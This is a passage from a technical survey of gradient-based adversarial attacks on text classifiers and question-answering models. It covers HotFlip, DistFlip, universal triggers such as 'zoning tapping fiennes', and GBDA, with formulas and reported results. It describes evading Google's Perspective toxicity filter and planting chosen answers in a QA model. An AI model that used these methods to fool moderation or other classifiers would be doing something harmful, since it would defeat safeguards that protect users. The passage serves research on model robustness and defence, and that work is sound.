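Liang and colleagues had already checked a misspelling against the gradient, after taking it from a list. It changed "film" to "flim". At the second letter, the derivative of the loss for the class Film was −0.0191 for "i" and 0.0071 for "l", so replacing "i" with "l" scores 0.0262. Replacing "l" with "i" at the third letter scores 0.0463. They looked only at the signs of the derivatives to confirm that the misspelling followed the gradient. HotFlip ranks all the letters at all the positions, so it doesn't need a list.

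The same score works for whole words, and there it has a simple geometric form. Let $w_a$ and $w_b$ be the embeddings of the two words and $g_i$ the gradient with respect to the embedding at position $i$. By the chain rule, the derivative for word $b$'s entry in the one-hot vector is $w_b \cdot g_i$, so

$$\text{score}(i, a \to b) = (w_b - w_a) \cdot g_i .$$

In the earlier two-dimensional example, "good" lies at (1, 0), "fine" at (1.5, 0.5) and "film" at (−1, 2), and the gradient at "good" is (0.2, 1.0). Moving from "good" to "fine" is a displacement of (0.5, 0.5), which scores 0.1 + 0.5 = 0.6. Moving to "film" is a displacement of (−2, 2), which scores −0.4 + 2 = 1.6. The attacker doesn't have to choose a step length, and so can't choose one too short to leave the original word. The score also uses the sizes of the derivatives, which Papernot and colleagues' rule of matching signs ignored.

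The method works with any differentiable loss, which explains why it is used so widely. *Reproducing HotFlip for Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Dense Retrieval* (2025) lists uses in machine translation, explaining models' decisions and producing extra training data. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) applies the embedding form of the score to a model's written-out reasoning to find the word swaps that would most hinder another model from learning from it.

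### Insertions, deletions and sequences of edits

HotFlip treats an insertion as a series of swaps. The classifier that Ebrahimi and colleagues attacked stores each word in a fixed number of slots and fills the unused ones with padding. Turning "cat" into "cart" changes the third slot from "t" to "r" and the fourth from padding to "t". HotFlip scores an insertion by adding the scores of all the swaps from the insertion point to the end of the word. It scores a deletion the same way, with the letters moving left.

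The score for an insertion near the start of a long word sums many terms, so it could be large for that reason alone. HotFlip corrects for this by dividing each score by the length of the vector that represents the edit. A vector for $N$ swaps contains $N$ entries of −1 and $N$ of +1, so its length is $\sqrt{2N}$, which is 1.41 for a single swap and 2 for the change from "cat" to "cart".

Fooling a classifier usually takes several edits, and each edit puts the old scores out of date. HotFlip therefore recomputes the gradient every time and adds up the scores along the way. If $x_{t-1}$ is the text just before edit $c_t$, a sequence of $r$ edits has the total score

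$$\sum_{t=1}^{r} \frac{\partial J(x_{t-1})}{\partial c_t} .$$

The beam search keeps the $b$ sequences with the highest totals and extends each by one more edit. Greedy search is the special case $b = 1$. It can miss an edit that ranks second at first but combines well with a later one.

The savings are large. With a beam of 10 and a budget of 5 flips, HotFlip needs about 10 × 5 = 50 forward passes and as many backward passes. Suppose the text has 200 characters and the alphabet 70 symbols. A beam search that ran the classifier on every possible flip would need about

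$$10 \times 5 \times 200 \times 70 = 700{,}000$$

queries. At a millisecond per pass, that is nearly 12 minutes instead of a tenth of a second.

### Why the estimate can be wrong

The swap score is a linear estimate, and linear estimates are reliable only for small steps. A swap is not a small step. With $d = w_b - w_a$ for the displacement and $H$ for the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, the true change is

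$$J(x') - J(x) = g \cdot d + \tfrac{1}{2}\, d^\top H d + \ldots,$$

and the score is only the first term. That term grows in proportion to the distance between the two tokens, so the score favours distant tokens. The second term grows with the square of the distance, so the estimate tends to be worst for those same tokens.

The step from "good" to "fine" is much closer to the direction of the gradient than the step to "film", with a cosine of 0.83 against 0.55, but "film" gets the higher score because it is four times as far from "good". Suppose that the loss curves downwards, with a second derivative of −0.5 in every direction. The true change in loss is then 0.6 − 0.125, or about 0.48, for "fine" and 1.6 − 2 = −0.4 for "film". The swap with the highest score would therefore make the classifier more confident in the correct label.

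The gradient badly underestimated the effect of changing "film" to "flim". The two swap scores add up to a predicted rise of 0.07 in the loss for Film. The classifier went from 99.6% confidence in Film to 99.0% confidence in Company, so the cross-entropy rose from 0.004 to at least 4.6, more than sixty times the prediction. The gradient was small because the softmax was nearly flat at the starting point. The attack only needs the order of the scores, so an error that shrinks them all alike does no harm. Curvature is more of a problem because it can change the order.

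How often the order is wrong depends on the model and the vocabulary. Ebrahimi and colleagues found the gradient a good guide on their character-level classifier, where relying on it took an average of one extra flip per text, according to their conference poster. The estimate is much rougher with whole vocabularies. Su, Nakov and Cardie (2024), in *Corpus Poisoning via Approximate Greedy Gradient Descent*, attacked search systems that compare embeddings of queries and passages, and checked the gradient's ranking of swaps against the true one. The gradient identified the best token 9% of the time and came within the top ten 58% of the time. That is far better than guessing at random among 30,000 tokens, but an attacker who always takes the gradient's first choice will usually miss the best swap.

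The usual remedy is to use the gradient only to shortlist candidate swaps, then choose among them by computing the true loss. The translation attack that Roth and colleagues describe does this, as does Greedy Coordinate Gradient, a 2023 attack on chat models. *White-to-Black* (Gil, Chai and colleagues, 2019) measured the benefit on a classifier of toxic comments. HotFlip with a beam of 10 needed an average of 4.5 character flips to change the label. The paper's variant, HotFlip+, which checks many of the candidate flips with a forward pass, needed an average of 3.2 with a beam of 3, but each attack took almost three times as long.

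Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Perturbations Propagate*, varied the length of the shortlist. Their targets were four versions of GPT-2 and two small Qwen2.5 models, which are language models from 2019 and 2024 that predict the next token of a text. The attack picks positions at random, uses the gradient to shortlist replacements for each, and makes a swap only if the true loss rises. On the smallest GPT-2, with up to 30% of the tokens changed, the results were:

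| Replacement tokens | Average loss per token |
|---|---|
| None (original text) | 3.92 |
| Random tokens | 8.52 |
| Gradient's first choice | 8.91 |
| Best of 100 shortlisted tokens | 11.65 |

The token ranked first by the gradient did little better than a random token. This comparison slightly understates the gradient's value, because the attack leaves a token alone when its only candidate fails to raise the loss, whereas the random control always makes the change. Even so, most of the attack's advantage came from checking several candidates. The benefit levels off quickly, from 0.22 per additional candidate at the start to 0.01 between 50 and 100 candidates. With a shortlist of 50, the attack beat random tokens at the same positions on all six models.

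The choice of positions for the shortlist also matters. The original HotFlip compares replacements at all positions, but many later papers use the name for a version that picks one position at random and considers replacements only there. Su and colleagues compared 150 candidates for one random position with 5 candidates for each of 30 positions. In more than 85% of cases, the set covering 30 positions contained the best candidate that any of their methods had found, compared with less than 13% for the single-position set.

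### Results on news articles

Ebrahimi and colleagues tested HotFlip on AG News, against a classifier that builds an embedding for each word from its characters and feeds these embeddings to an LSTM. The attack used a beam of 10 and could change at most 10% of the characters in a text. It could not turn a word into another word in the vocabulary, since that might alter the meaning. *Robustness in Both Domains* (2025) describes the same danger in text-to-image systems, where changing one letter can turn one word into another and put a different object in the picture.

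In the HotFlip experiments, an attack counted as successful only if the classifier gave the wrong label with at least a chosen level of confidence. Even at 0.9, HotFlip succeeded on more than 90% of the texts. At 0.5, it changed an average of 4.18% of the characters, or about 8 in a text of 200. Around 80% of its edits were flips, and most of the rest were deletions. Greedy search did less well, especially when the required confidence was high, and an attack that tried random character changes without gradients was weaker still.

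The paper's best-known examples need only one character. Changing "mood" to "mooP" in a report about the centenary of Soweto changes the classifier's label from World to Science and Technology, with 95% confidence. But the classifier was only 57% confident in the original label, so it was easy to change. The average of 4.18% better reflects the effort an attack usually takes.

The classifier's embeddings help explain why such small edits work. A character-level model computes an embedding for any string of letters, even a misspelling. When "talk" becomes "taln", the new embedding is close to those of "tall", "tale" and "talent", and "talk" is no longer among its nearest neighbours. Similarly, "llps", made from "Alps", is close to "lips" and "laps". One wrong letter can therefore affect the classifier like a completely different word, while a human reader sees a typing error.

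To check that readers still understood the articles, Ebrahimi and colleagues had crowd workers label the topics of 600 articles, half of which HotFlip had altered. Every altered article fooled the classifier. The workers' median accuracy was 87.49% on the originals and 85.71% on the altered articles, which is good evidence that readers can still identify the topic after the edits. But identifying the topic is an easy test, since a reader can recognise a sports report with several words missing. The experiment also did not measure whether people noticed the errors. A spelling checker run before the classifier would probably catch many of them, as it did with TextBugger's misspellings.

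### Training on the altered texts

HotFlip is fast enough to generate new adversarial texts throughout training, so Ebrahimi and colleagues could compare training on real edits with training on perturbed embeddings. For the latter, they adapted the method of Miyato and colleagues to character embeddings. A third classifier trained on texts with random character changes. To save time, the HotFlip version computed the gradient once per text and made all the highest-scoring flips together, changing 20% of the characters. They then attacked each classifier with the full beam search, using flips only:

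| Training | Error on unaltered texts | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 8.27% | 98.16% |
| Perturbed embeddings | 8.03% | 87.43% |
| Random character changes | 8.60% | 95.63% |
| HotFlip edits | 7.65% | 69.32% |

Training on HotFlip's edits gave the best result in both columns. The classifier trained this way misclassified about 47 fewer of the 7,600 test articles than the one trained ordinarily. Training on perturbed embeddings also helped, but much less against the attack, which supports Miyato and colleagues' warning that their method was not a defence. The comparison favours HotFlip because the attack made the same kind of edit that its classifier had seen in training. It doesn't measure resistance to insertions, deletions or other types of attack.

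Even after adversarial training, the attack still succeeds 69% of the time, so it is far from defeated. Ebrahimi and colleagues attribute this mainly to training the classifier against a quick one-shot attack and then testing it against a beam search. They point out that researchers had seen the same problem with images, where the strongest attacks are too slow to use in training. Later work has also sought guarantees, and *CERT-ED* (2024) offers a way to certify that no attack within a given number of edits can change a classifier's label, whatever search the attacker uses.

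### Replacing whole words

A reader can usually see through a wrong letter, but a wrong word may change what the sentence says. If HotFlip replaces "good" with "bad" in "this was a good movie", the classifier ought to change its label. For their word-level test, Ebrahimi and colleagues therefore allowed a swap only if the embeddings of the two words had a cosine similarity above 0.8 and both words were the same part of speech. They also ruled out replacing very common words such as "the", and swapping one form of a word for another. *OutFlip* (2021) writes the main conditions as a constrained maximisation, which in the notation used here is

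$$\max_{i,\,b} \ (w_b - w_a) \cdot g_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad \cos(w_a, w_b) \ge 0.8, \quad \text{POS}(a) = \text{POS}(b),$$

where POS stands for part of speech. In the two-dimensional example, the cosine between "good" and "fine" is 0.95, so that swap is allowed. The cosine between "good" and "film" is −0.45, which rules "film" out despite its higher score.

Under these rules, HotFlip produced only 41 adversarial examples with one or two swaps against a convolutional network trained on SST, or 2% of the test sentences the network had classified correctly. In one of them, a critic calls "enigma" a good name for a film "this deliberately obtuse and unapproachable". Replacing "good" with "terrific" makes the network classify the sentence as positive, though a human reader still recognises a complaint. Ebrahimi and colleagues concluded that such examples were too rare to pose much of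 a threat to word-level models.

That conclusion depends heavily on which swaps are allowed. *Gradient-based Analysis of NLP Models is Manipulable* (2020) ran HotFlip on a different sentiment classifier, swapping tokens until the predicted label changed. A single swap was enough for 31.7% of the texts. The two percentages are not strictly comparable because the models differ, but the limits on changes in meaning probably account for most of the gap. If so, some of the extra successes are texts whose correct label also changed. A cosine similarity limit does not fully prevent this, since it can let antonyms through.

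The same experiment exposed another weakness of the swap score. The researchers altered the classifier so that its gradients were misleading, and HotFlip then typically used its first swap on the first token of the text. About the same share of texts, 31.4%, now needed two swaps instead of one. The model was not much harder to fool, but its gradient had become a worse guide to which swaps would fool it, so a defence that works only by spoiling the gradient can look stronger than it is.

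### Training a network to imitate the attack

HotFlip needs access to the model's parameters, and it starts from scratch on every text. Gil and colleagues got around both limits by training a second network to predict which flip HotFlip would make. Training one model to reproduce the behaviour of another procedure is called distillation, and they named their attacker DistFlip. They built it in three steps:

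1. Train a source classifier on Wikipedia comments that people have labelled as toxic or not toxic.
2. Run HotFlip on 13,815 toxic comments until the source classifier gives the label "toxic" a probability below 0.15, and record every intermediate text together with the flip that came next.
3. Train a network on these pairs, so that it reads a text and outputs a position and a new character.

To attack a new comment, DistFlip makes one flip, reads the result, and makes another. It needs no gradient and no search. Gil and colleagues trained several versions on the output of different searches. The best, DistFlip+, learned from HotFlip+, the search that checks its candidates with forward passes. On the source classifier, the averages were:

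| Attack | Flips per text | Flips, without the hardest 15% of texts | Relative time per attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| DistFlip+ | 5.05 | 1.88 | 1 |
| HotFlip, greedy | 13.8 | 2.24 | 16.7 |
| HotFlip, beam of 5 | 4.6 | 2.18 | 19.4 |
| HotFlip, beam of 10 | 4.5 | 2.16 | 38.6 |
| HotFlip+ | 3.2 | 1.66 | 108 |
| Random flips | 56.0 | 24.57 | not reported |

The hardest texts consist mostly of repeated profanities, so an attacker has to disguise the same word many times. Greedy search does badly on these texts but almost as well as beam search on the rest. DistFlip+ needs slightly more flips overall than HotFlip with a beam, but it is 19 to 39 times faster, at 12 milliseconds per flip on a 2017 graphics card. On the easier texts, it needs fewer flips than HotFlip with a beam of 10, presumably because it learned from the more thorough search.

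Annotators still judged 87.6% of the altered toxic comments to be toxic, compared with 89.8% of the unaltered ones. This check used a version trained on the output of HotFlip with a beam of 5.

Gil and colleagues then attacked Google's Perspective API, which estimates the probability that a comment is toxic and whose parameters they could not see. They treated a probability above 0.7 as toxic, below 0.3 as not toxic, and in between as uncertain. DistFlip+ altered 136 toxic comments, stopping as soon as the source classifier's probability fell below 0.5, so the attack received no feedback from Perspective. After an average of 5.0 flips, 42% of the comments had moved from toxic to uncertain or not toxic. The average probability fell from 0.9 to 0.67, just below the threshold for toxic. Some scores fell much further. Changing "sucks" to "xuxks" lowered the score of one comment from 0.93 to 0.22.

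## Short word sequences that mislead a classifier on any input

HotFlip and DistFlip must compute new edits for every text. In 2019, two research groups independently developed an attack that avoids this by using a short sequence of words that causes an error when added to any input of a task. Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, called such sequences universal adversarial triggers. In their best-known example, a sentiment classifier labels 86.2% of positive film reviews correctly, but only 29.1% when the words "zoning tapping fiennes" come first.

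Finding a trigger requires access to a model's gradients, but an attacker can then publish it for others to use without that access or any expertise. Triggers are also useful for studying a model. A trigger that works on hundreds of reviews must exploit something the model does in general, whereas an edit that works on one review may depend on a quirk of that review.

### One objective for a whole dataset

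The attacker puts a sequence of $m$ trigger tokens, $t = (t_1, \ldots, t_m)$, before or after each text $x$ and looks for the sequence with the lowest average loss:

$$\min_{t} \ \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\big[\, L(\tilde y, f([t; x])) \,\big].$$

Here $f$ is the classifier, $[t; x]$ is the text with the trigger attached, $\tilde y$ is the label the attacker wants, and $L$ is the cross-entropy for that label. $D$ is the set of texts under attack, usually all those that share one correct label, such as the positive reviews. An untargeted attacker instead maximises the average loss for the correct label.

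The objective has no term for the distance between the original text and the modified one. The attacker keeps all the original words and limits only the length of the trigger, so the correct label should stay the same as long as the trigger is irrelevant to it. Adding "amazing" to a negative review partly changes what the review says, so Wallace and colleagues excluded a list of sentiment words when searching for triggers for film reviews.

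The same idea works on embeddings. *Universal Adversarial Perturbation for Text Classification* (2019) describes an attack that adds one fixed vector to the embedding of every token, whatever the text. As with other embedding perturbations, the result can't be entered as text.

### Searching with an averaged gradient

Wallace and colleagues adapted HotFlip's swap score to this objective. Their search runs as follows:

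1. Choose a length and fill the trigger with a neutral word, for example "the the the".
2. Attach the trigger to a batch of texts and compute the gradient of the loss at each trigger position, averaged over the batch.
3. Use the averaged gradient to score every token in the vocabulary as a replacement at each position.
4. Working from left to right, run the model on the batch with the best-scoring candidates and keep the sequences with the lowest true loss.
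5. Repeat with further batches until the trigger stops changing.

With $\bar g_i$ for the averaged gradient at position $i$, the third step ranks the tokens $b$ by

$$(w_b - w_{t_i}) \cdot \bar g_i .$$

The attacker wants to reduce the loss for the target label, so the lowest score is best. The score is linear in the gradient, so scoring a candidate with the average gradient gives the average of its scores on the individual texts. Suppose one candidate would lower the loss by 0.9 on one review but raise it by 0.7 on another, while a second candidate would lower it by 0.5 and 0.4. The average reductions are 0.1 and 0.45, so the second candidate ranks first, even though the other works better on the first review. Ranking takes one dot product per token in the vocabulary, regardless of how many texts are in the batch.

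Checking several candidates with the true loss greatly improved the triggers, as it did for attacks on single texts. A wider beam made little difference for classifiers but helped considerably with question answering. The starting word hardly mattered, and repeated searches ended at similar losses, which suggests that a model has many effective triggers.

### Stepping and projecting instead

The other group, Behjati, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, used projection in *Universal Adversarial Attacks on Text Classifiers*. They start from random words and, after each gradient step, project to the vocabulary word with the highest cosine similarity. (The printed formula minimises the similarity, but the text and the diagram make clear that it should be maximised.) The search goes through the dataset, updating the same few words on each text.

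Wallace and colleagues tried a similar method, using Euclidean distance instead of cosine similarity, and found that it converged more slowly than the swap score. Arockiaraj, Feng and colleagues later measured the difference on SST with three-word triggers in *Universal Adversarial Triggers* (2026). Their classifier labelled 91.0% of positive reviews correctly. Projection found a trigger that reduced this to 68.0%, and the swap score found one that reduced it to 8.6%. Sampling random words and keeping those with the lowest loss reduced it to 11.3%, so projection did worse than a search without gradients. On negative reviews, accuracy fell from 89.3% to 39.0% with projection, 9.3% with the swap score and 20.3% with random sampling. All three methods could use sentiment words, so they all look stronger than they would under the rules Wallace's group used.

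On AG News, Behjati and colleagues nevertheless reduced an LSTM's accuracy from 93.4% to 49.7% by putting the single word "abandonware" in front of every article. Three words reduced it to 25.4%. This is about the lowest figure possible for this kind of attack, because the classifier was assigning almost every article to Science and Technology, the correct label for a quarter of them. Five random words reduced accuracy by only about 5 percentage points.

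But the one-word result depends on the network and the word's position. The same attack left accuracy at 89.1% for an LSTM that reads in both directions and 87.9% for one that averages its state over all the words. Against the original LSTM, one word at the end of the article left accuracy at 88.7%. Three words at the beginning reduced accuracy to below 29% for all three networks.

Accuracy also depended heavily on the target label. A single word aimed at Science and Technology reduced it to 55.7%, but words aimed at the other three topics left it between 79% and 85%. Behjati and colleagues suggest that this is because technical vocabulary rarely appears in other kinds of news, which makes it a strong sign of one label.

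### Film reviews and sentence pairs

"Zoning tapping fiennes" flipped predictions from positive to negative in a bidirectional LSTM trained on SST. "Comedy comedy blutarsky" flipped them from negative to positive, reducing accuracy on negative reviews from 86.6% to 23.6%. Longer sequences were more effective. On positive reviews, one word reduced accuracy to 46%, and ten words reduced it to 13%.

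A second classifier used ELMo, which computes each word's embedding from its characters and context. ELMo has no fixed table of word embeddings to search, so Wallace and colleagues optimised the characters of one invented four-character word for each direction of attack. Each word reduced accuracy from about 90% to about 52%.

For SNLI, they put one word in front of the hypothesis, the second sentence of each pair. They averaged the gradients of two models, ESIM and the Decomposable Attention model, and kept a third model, which combines Decomposable Attention with ELMo, out of the search. For pairs in which the first sentence entails the second, the accuracies were:

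| Model | No word added | "nobody" | "never" | "championship" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESIM | 89.49% | 0.03% | 0.50% | 0.83% |
| Decomposable Attention | 89.46% | 0.15% | 1.07% | 0.06% |
| With ELMo (not in the search) | 90.88% | 0.50% | 0.15% | 0.77% |

With "nobody" in front, the Decomposable Attention model classified 99.43% of these pairs as contradictions. Neutral pairs were nearly as easy to attack. Accuracy on contradictions fell much less, by an average of 8 to 19 percentage points.

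These near-zero figures need careful interpretation because a negation such as "nobody" or "never" at the start of a hypothesis may change its meaning. Wallace and colleagues did not ask readers which label the altered pairs deserved. The triggers still show that a single word outweighs everything else in both sentences, which is a fault in the model even where the correct label is debatable.

### Planting an answer in a passage

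On SQuAD, Wallace and colleagues tried to make the model answer with a phrase they had chosen. They placed the phrase inside the trigger, held it fixed, and optimised the words around it. The loss was the sum of the cross-entropies for the first and last words of the phrase. Each trigger had to work on any passage with any question of one type. The planted answers were "to kill american people" for "why" questions, "donald trump" for "who", "january 2014" for "when" and "new york" for "where". An attack counted as a success only if the model returned exactly the planted answer.

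They searched on BiDAF, a question-answering network, and then tried the triggers on three models that had played no part in the search: QANet, which has a different architecture, and two versions of BiDAF with other ways of representing words. The figures in brackets are the success rates for the planted phrase alone, without the optimised words:

| Question | BiDAF | QANet | BiDAF with ELMo | BiDAF with characters |
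|---|---|---|---|---|
| Why | 31.6% (0.6%) | 14.2% (3.2%) | 49.7% (12.9%) | 20.6% (0.0%) |
| Who | 48.3% (13.8%) | 21.9% (14.5%) | 4.2% (1.0%) | 15.4% (10.4%) |
| When | 44.0% (28.6%) | 20.8% (19.2%) | 31.4% (26.5%) | 18.0% (7.7%) |
| Where | 46.7% (16.9%) | 9.4% (5.4%) | 5.9% (0.6%) | 9.4% (0.2%) |

The optimised words clearly contribute to the attack's success on BiDAF. On the other models, part of the success comes from the planted phrase, so the raw success rates overstate how well the optimised words transfer. On QANet, for example, the "when" trigger's success rate is less than 2 percentage points higher than that of "january 2014" by itself. Searching on two copies of BiDAF with different random starting weights produced a different trigger in nine cases and improved transfer in seven of them.

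In the paper's abstract, Wallace and colleagues report that 72% of "why" questions received the planted answer. They got that figure on the ELMo version after removing words from the trigger, querying that model to see which removals helped. The figure is therefore not a pure transfer result, but it shows that the original trigger contained words useful only against BiDAF.

An attacker can also change the planted answer without running the search again. Using "bomb in the classroom" as the new answer raised the "why" trigger's success rate on BiDAF from 31.6% to 44.5%. "Los angeles" and "april 2015" also did slightly better than the phrases they replaced, and only the new name for "who" did worse, at 40.8%. The same paper applies the search to GPT-2, where the loss covers generated text instead of a label or an answer.

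### Why a few words are enough

Many SNLI triggers are words that give the label away in the training data. Pointwise mutual information (PMI) measures this by comparing how often a word and a label occur together with how often they would do so by chance:

$$\text{PMI}(\text{word}, \text{label}) = \log \frac{p(\text{word}, \text{label})}{p(\text{word})\, p(\text{label})} .$$

If a third of all pairs are contradictions, but 90% of pairs whose hypothesis contains a certain word are, that word's PMI with "contradiction" is $\log(0.9/0.33)$, or about 1. A word with no connection to the label scores 0. Wallace and colleagues added 100 to every count before calculating PMI so that a word could not score highly from only a few occurrences.

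The trigger "nobody" has the highest PMI with contradiction of any word in SNLI's hypotheses, and the triggers "sleeping", "cats" and "aliens" are above the 99th percentile. High-PMI words also work as triggers when chosen without a gradient search. Wallace and colleagues took "no", "tv" and "naked" from the top of the PMI list and put each in front of entailed hypotheses, which reduced the Decomposable Attention model's accuracy to between 1.5% and 3.8%.

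Such words exist because SNLI's annotation procedure left patterns in the hypotheses that reveal the label. Singla, Parekh and colleagues (2021) report in *MINIMAL* that a model that sees only the hypothesis can reach 67% accuracy on SNLI, about twice the accuracy of guessing. They also searched for triggers using hypotheses alone and found words such as "zebras" and "monkeys", which reduced accuracy on entailed pairs to below 1%. A model that compared the premise with the hypothesis would be much harder to mislead this way.

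The same account may explain why triggers rarely turn other labels into entailment. Models tend to predict entailment when the two sentences share many words. A fixed trigger cannot increase the overlap, because it does not depend on the first sentence. The words the search returned for entailment fit the PMI pattern less well, and "conspicuous" was only at the 22nd percentile.

The explanation is weaker for SQuAD. Wallace and colleagues used pointwise mutual information (PMI) to find which words tend to occur within four tokens of the answer to each type of question. The trigger for "why" questions contains "because", the word most strongly associated with the position before a "why" answer. But "how" is also in a trigger, even though it never occurs that close before a "who" answer. They also made triggers by drawing randomly from the ten words with the highest PMI. The best of 20 attempts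 per question type did barely better on average than the planted phrase alone, and for "why" questions the best attempt never succeeded on any model.

Matching answers to the question type explains more of the triggers' success. Wallace and colleagues cut every question down to its question word, so that "when was the battle?" became "when?". The triggers then succeeded on BiDAF every time for "who", "when" and "where", and 96% of the time for "why". Given only the question word, the model picks the phrase that looks most like a date, a person or a place, and the trigger contains one. Word order also matters. Shuffling the words around the planted phrase reduced the average success rate of the "why" trigger from 31.6% to 1.7%, which associations between single words and question types cannot explain.

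### Triggers that read like English

*A Survey On Universal Adversarial Attack* (2021) notes that people can easily detect nonsensical sequences such as "zoning tapping fiennes". A filter for rare words or improbable sequences would also catch them. Song, Yu and colleagues (2020) point out in *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification* that these three words occur an average of 14 times each in SST's training data, compared with 6,700 for the words of ordinary reviews.

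Song and colleagues answered the objection by searching among the outputs of a text generator. The generator turns a vector of random numbers, $n$, into a short phrase. The attack computes how the classifier's loss depends on $n$ and moves the vector accordingly:

$$n \leftarrow \operatorname{Proj}_{\|n - n_0\| \le \epsilon}\big(n + \eta\, \nabla_n L\big).$$

Here $L$ is the loss for the correct label, which this attack increases, $\eta$ is the step size, and $n_0$ is the starting vector. As in T-PGD, Proj enforces the limit $\epsilon$, in this case because the generator produces garbled text from unusual vectors. The generator turns any vector into words, so the attack doesn't need to look for a nearby word. The attack runs from 256 starting points and chooses the final phrase by a weighted sum of the classifier's accuracy and the phrase's average loss under GPT-2, which is low for fluent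 text.

They compared this method with Wallace's search and with two controls that use no gradient. Each control simply takes the most damaging of 256 random candidates. With eight-word triggers, the classifiers' accuracies were:

| Trigger | SST, positive | SST, negative | SNLI, entailment | SNLI, neutral | SNLI, contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.0% | 82.6% | 89.8% | 86.5% | 79.8% |
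| Wallace's search | 15.5% | 2.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 23.0% |
| Best random words | 41.6% | 20.1% | 0.0% | 7.8% | 50.8% |
| Natural phrase, with gradient | 27.0% | 8.6% | 0.0% | 3.3% | 26.8% |
| Best random natural phrase | 43.2% | 39.7% | 0.0% | 8.0% | 42.8% |

Natural phrases are somewhat less effective than unrestricted words but still greatly reduce the classifier's accuracy. On SNLI's entailed pairs, the random-text control also succeeds completely, so success there is almost no evidence of an attack's quality. Using the gradient does improve on random text for film reviews and contradictions.

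The phrases are more natural than the earlier triggers, but not fully natural. When workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk compared triggers in pairs, they chose the new phrase as more natural in 77.8% of judgements and Wallace's in 10.9%. With a real text attached, they judged 44.3% of the new attacks natural, compared with 22.8% of the old ones and 83.1% of unaltered texts. Making the phrases more fluent weakened the attack only slightly. Accuracy on negative reviews was 8.6%, and would have been 7.7% without the GPT-2 term.

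A meaningful trigger can change the correct label, while a reader can ignore gibberish such as "zoning tapping fiennes". One of the SNLI phrases is "he was jailed". Added to a hypothesis, it makes a new claim that the first sentence almost never supports, so the pair is no longer an entailment and the classifier is right to change its answer. The sentiment phrases are less likely to change the correct label, because Song and colleagues kept the ban on sentiment words. "Combined energy efficiency" reduced accuracy on negative reviews from 82.6% to 20.0%, and those words seem unlikely to turn a bad review into a good one.

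Arockiaraj and colleagues kept Wallace's search and added two conditions. Candidates must fit a common part-of-speech pattern, such as adverb-adjective-noun, and the loss penalizes phrases to which GPT-2 assigns low probability. They report SST accuracies of 4% on positive reviews and 12% on negative ones. The 12% is slightly worse for the attacker than the 9% that the unrestricted search achieved on the same classifier.

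The search could use sentiment words, so its triggers are poor evidence that natural triggers work. They include "irredeemably disgusting garbage" for positive reviews and "wondrously radiant vitality" for negative ones. A person who read "irredeemably disgusting garbage" before a positive review might well call the whole text negative, or at least mixed. Putting "bad bad bad" in front of positive reviews had already reduced accuracy to 38%.

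The same paper tests a defence that generates triggers and trains the classifier on texts containing them, repeating both steps for 100 rounds. Accuracy on negative reviews with a newly generated trigger rose to 48.8%, from 3.0% according to the results table or 12% according to the abstract. Accuracy on unaltered reviews did not fall.

### Triggers without training data

Wallace's search on SNLI used about 9,000 labelled pairs, which an outside attacker may not have. Singla and colleagues replaced them with text extracted from the model. They start from "the the … the" and use swap scores to find words that make the classifier as confident as possible in one label. On SST this produces strings such as "energizes captivated energizes enthrall" for the positive label. A few hundred of these strings then replace real texts in the ordinary trigger search. The resulting triggers reduced accuracy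 on SST's positive reviews from 93.6% to 9.6%, the same as triggers made with real data. On negative reviews, accuracy fell from 80.3% to 8.1%, compared with 7.9% using real data. The attacker still needs the model's gradients. Some of the triggers also contain plainly negative words such as "useless", although Singla and colleagues say they removed sentiment words from the vocabulary.

*Exploring the Vulnerability of Natural Language Processing Models via Universal Adversarial Texts*, by Li, Liu and colleagues, describes an attack that needs only one example, which the attacker can write by hand. A gradient from a single text is unreliable, so the attacker makes ten slightly altered copies of its embeddings, for instance by adding random noise, and averages their gradients. In most of the paper's tests, the attack achieved more than half the success rate of Wallace's search, but it failed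 completely on some convolutional networks.

They then compared three kinds of classifier. A convolutional network applies filters to short runs of words, and theirs kept only each filter's strongest response. A self-attention model computes each word's representation as a weighted mixture of all the words in the text. The third was an LSTM. Each was tested with word embeddings learned from scratch, with two sets of ready-made embeddings (GloVe and FastText), and with the outputs of BERT. The success rates of Wallace's search on SST-2, Yelp reviews and AG News, in that order, were:

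| Embeddings | LSTM | Convolutional network | Self-attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned from scratch | 53 / 55 / 30% | 100 / 100 / 100% | 43 / 15 / 2% |
| GloVe | 43 / 81 / 30% | 100 / 91 / 88% | 100 / 97 / 0% |
| FastText | 85 / 58 / 20% | 100 / 100 / 100% | 100 / 98 / 10% |
| BERT | 43 / 16 / 0% | 25 / 24 / 4% | 16 / 10 / 0% |

Li, Liu and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks and LSTMs are more vulnerable than self-attention models. The table supports this for convolutional networks, except where self-attention does equally badly. Convolutional networks are probably more vulnerable because a filter's strongest response counts in full wherever it occurs, so one trigger word can outweigh a long review. Self-attention is less vulnerable than the LSTM when the model learns its own embeddings, but more vulnerable on both sentiment datasets when it uses GloVe or FastText.

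Embeddings also affected transfer. On SST-2, triggers found on an LSTM with FastText embeddings worked almost as well on the other two architectures with the same embeddings, but hardly at all on models that used BERT. However, the self-attention models had only one attention layer, and BERT's weights stayed fixed during training, so the results are weak evidence about transfer to a full BERT classifier. When Song and colleagues tested natural triggers from an LSTM on such a classifier, its accuracy on SST fell by 14 percentage points for positive reviews and 51 for negative ones.

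## Optimising a probability distribution over tokens

HotFlip and the trigger search replace one real token with another, so the attacker has to use gradients to predict the effect of a large change in the input. An attacker can instead give every token in the vocabulary a weight at every position, feed the model the weighted mixture, and adjust the weights by ordinary gradient descent, choosing real tokens only at the end. This is called a relaxation because it replaces a discrete problem with a continuous one. Guo and colleagues used this approach in their 2021 attack, GBDA (Gradient-based Distributional Attack), which targets transformers, the family of self-attention models that includes BERT and GPT-2.

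### From token scores to a mixed embedding

GBDA keeps its weights in a matrix $\Theta$ of token logits, with one row for each position in the text and one column for each token in the vocabulary. For the nine-word film review and a vocabulary of 30,000, that makes 270,000 adjustable numbers. Softmax turns row $i$ into a list of probabilities $\pi_i$, and drawing one token from each row, independently, produces a text $z$. The attacker wants a matrix whose texts fool the classifier on average:

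$$\min_\Theta \ \mathbb{E}_{z \sim P_\Theta}\, \ell(z, y).$$

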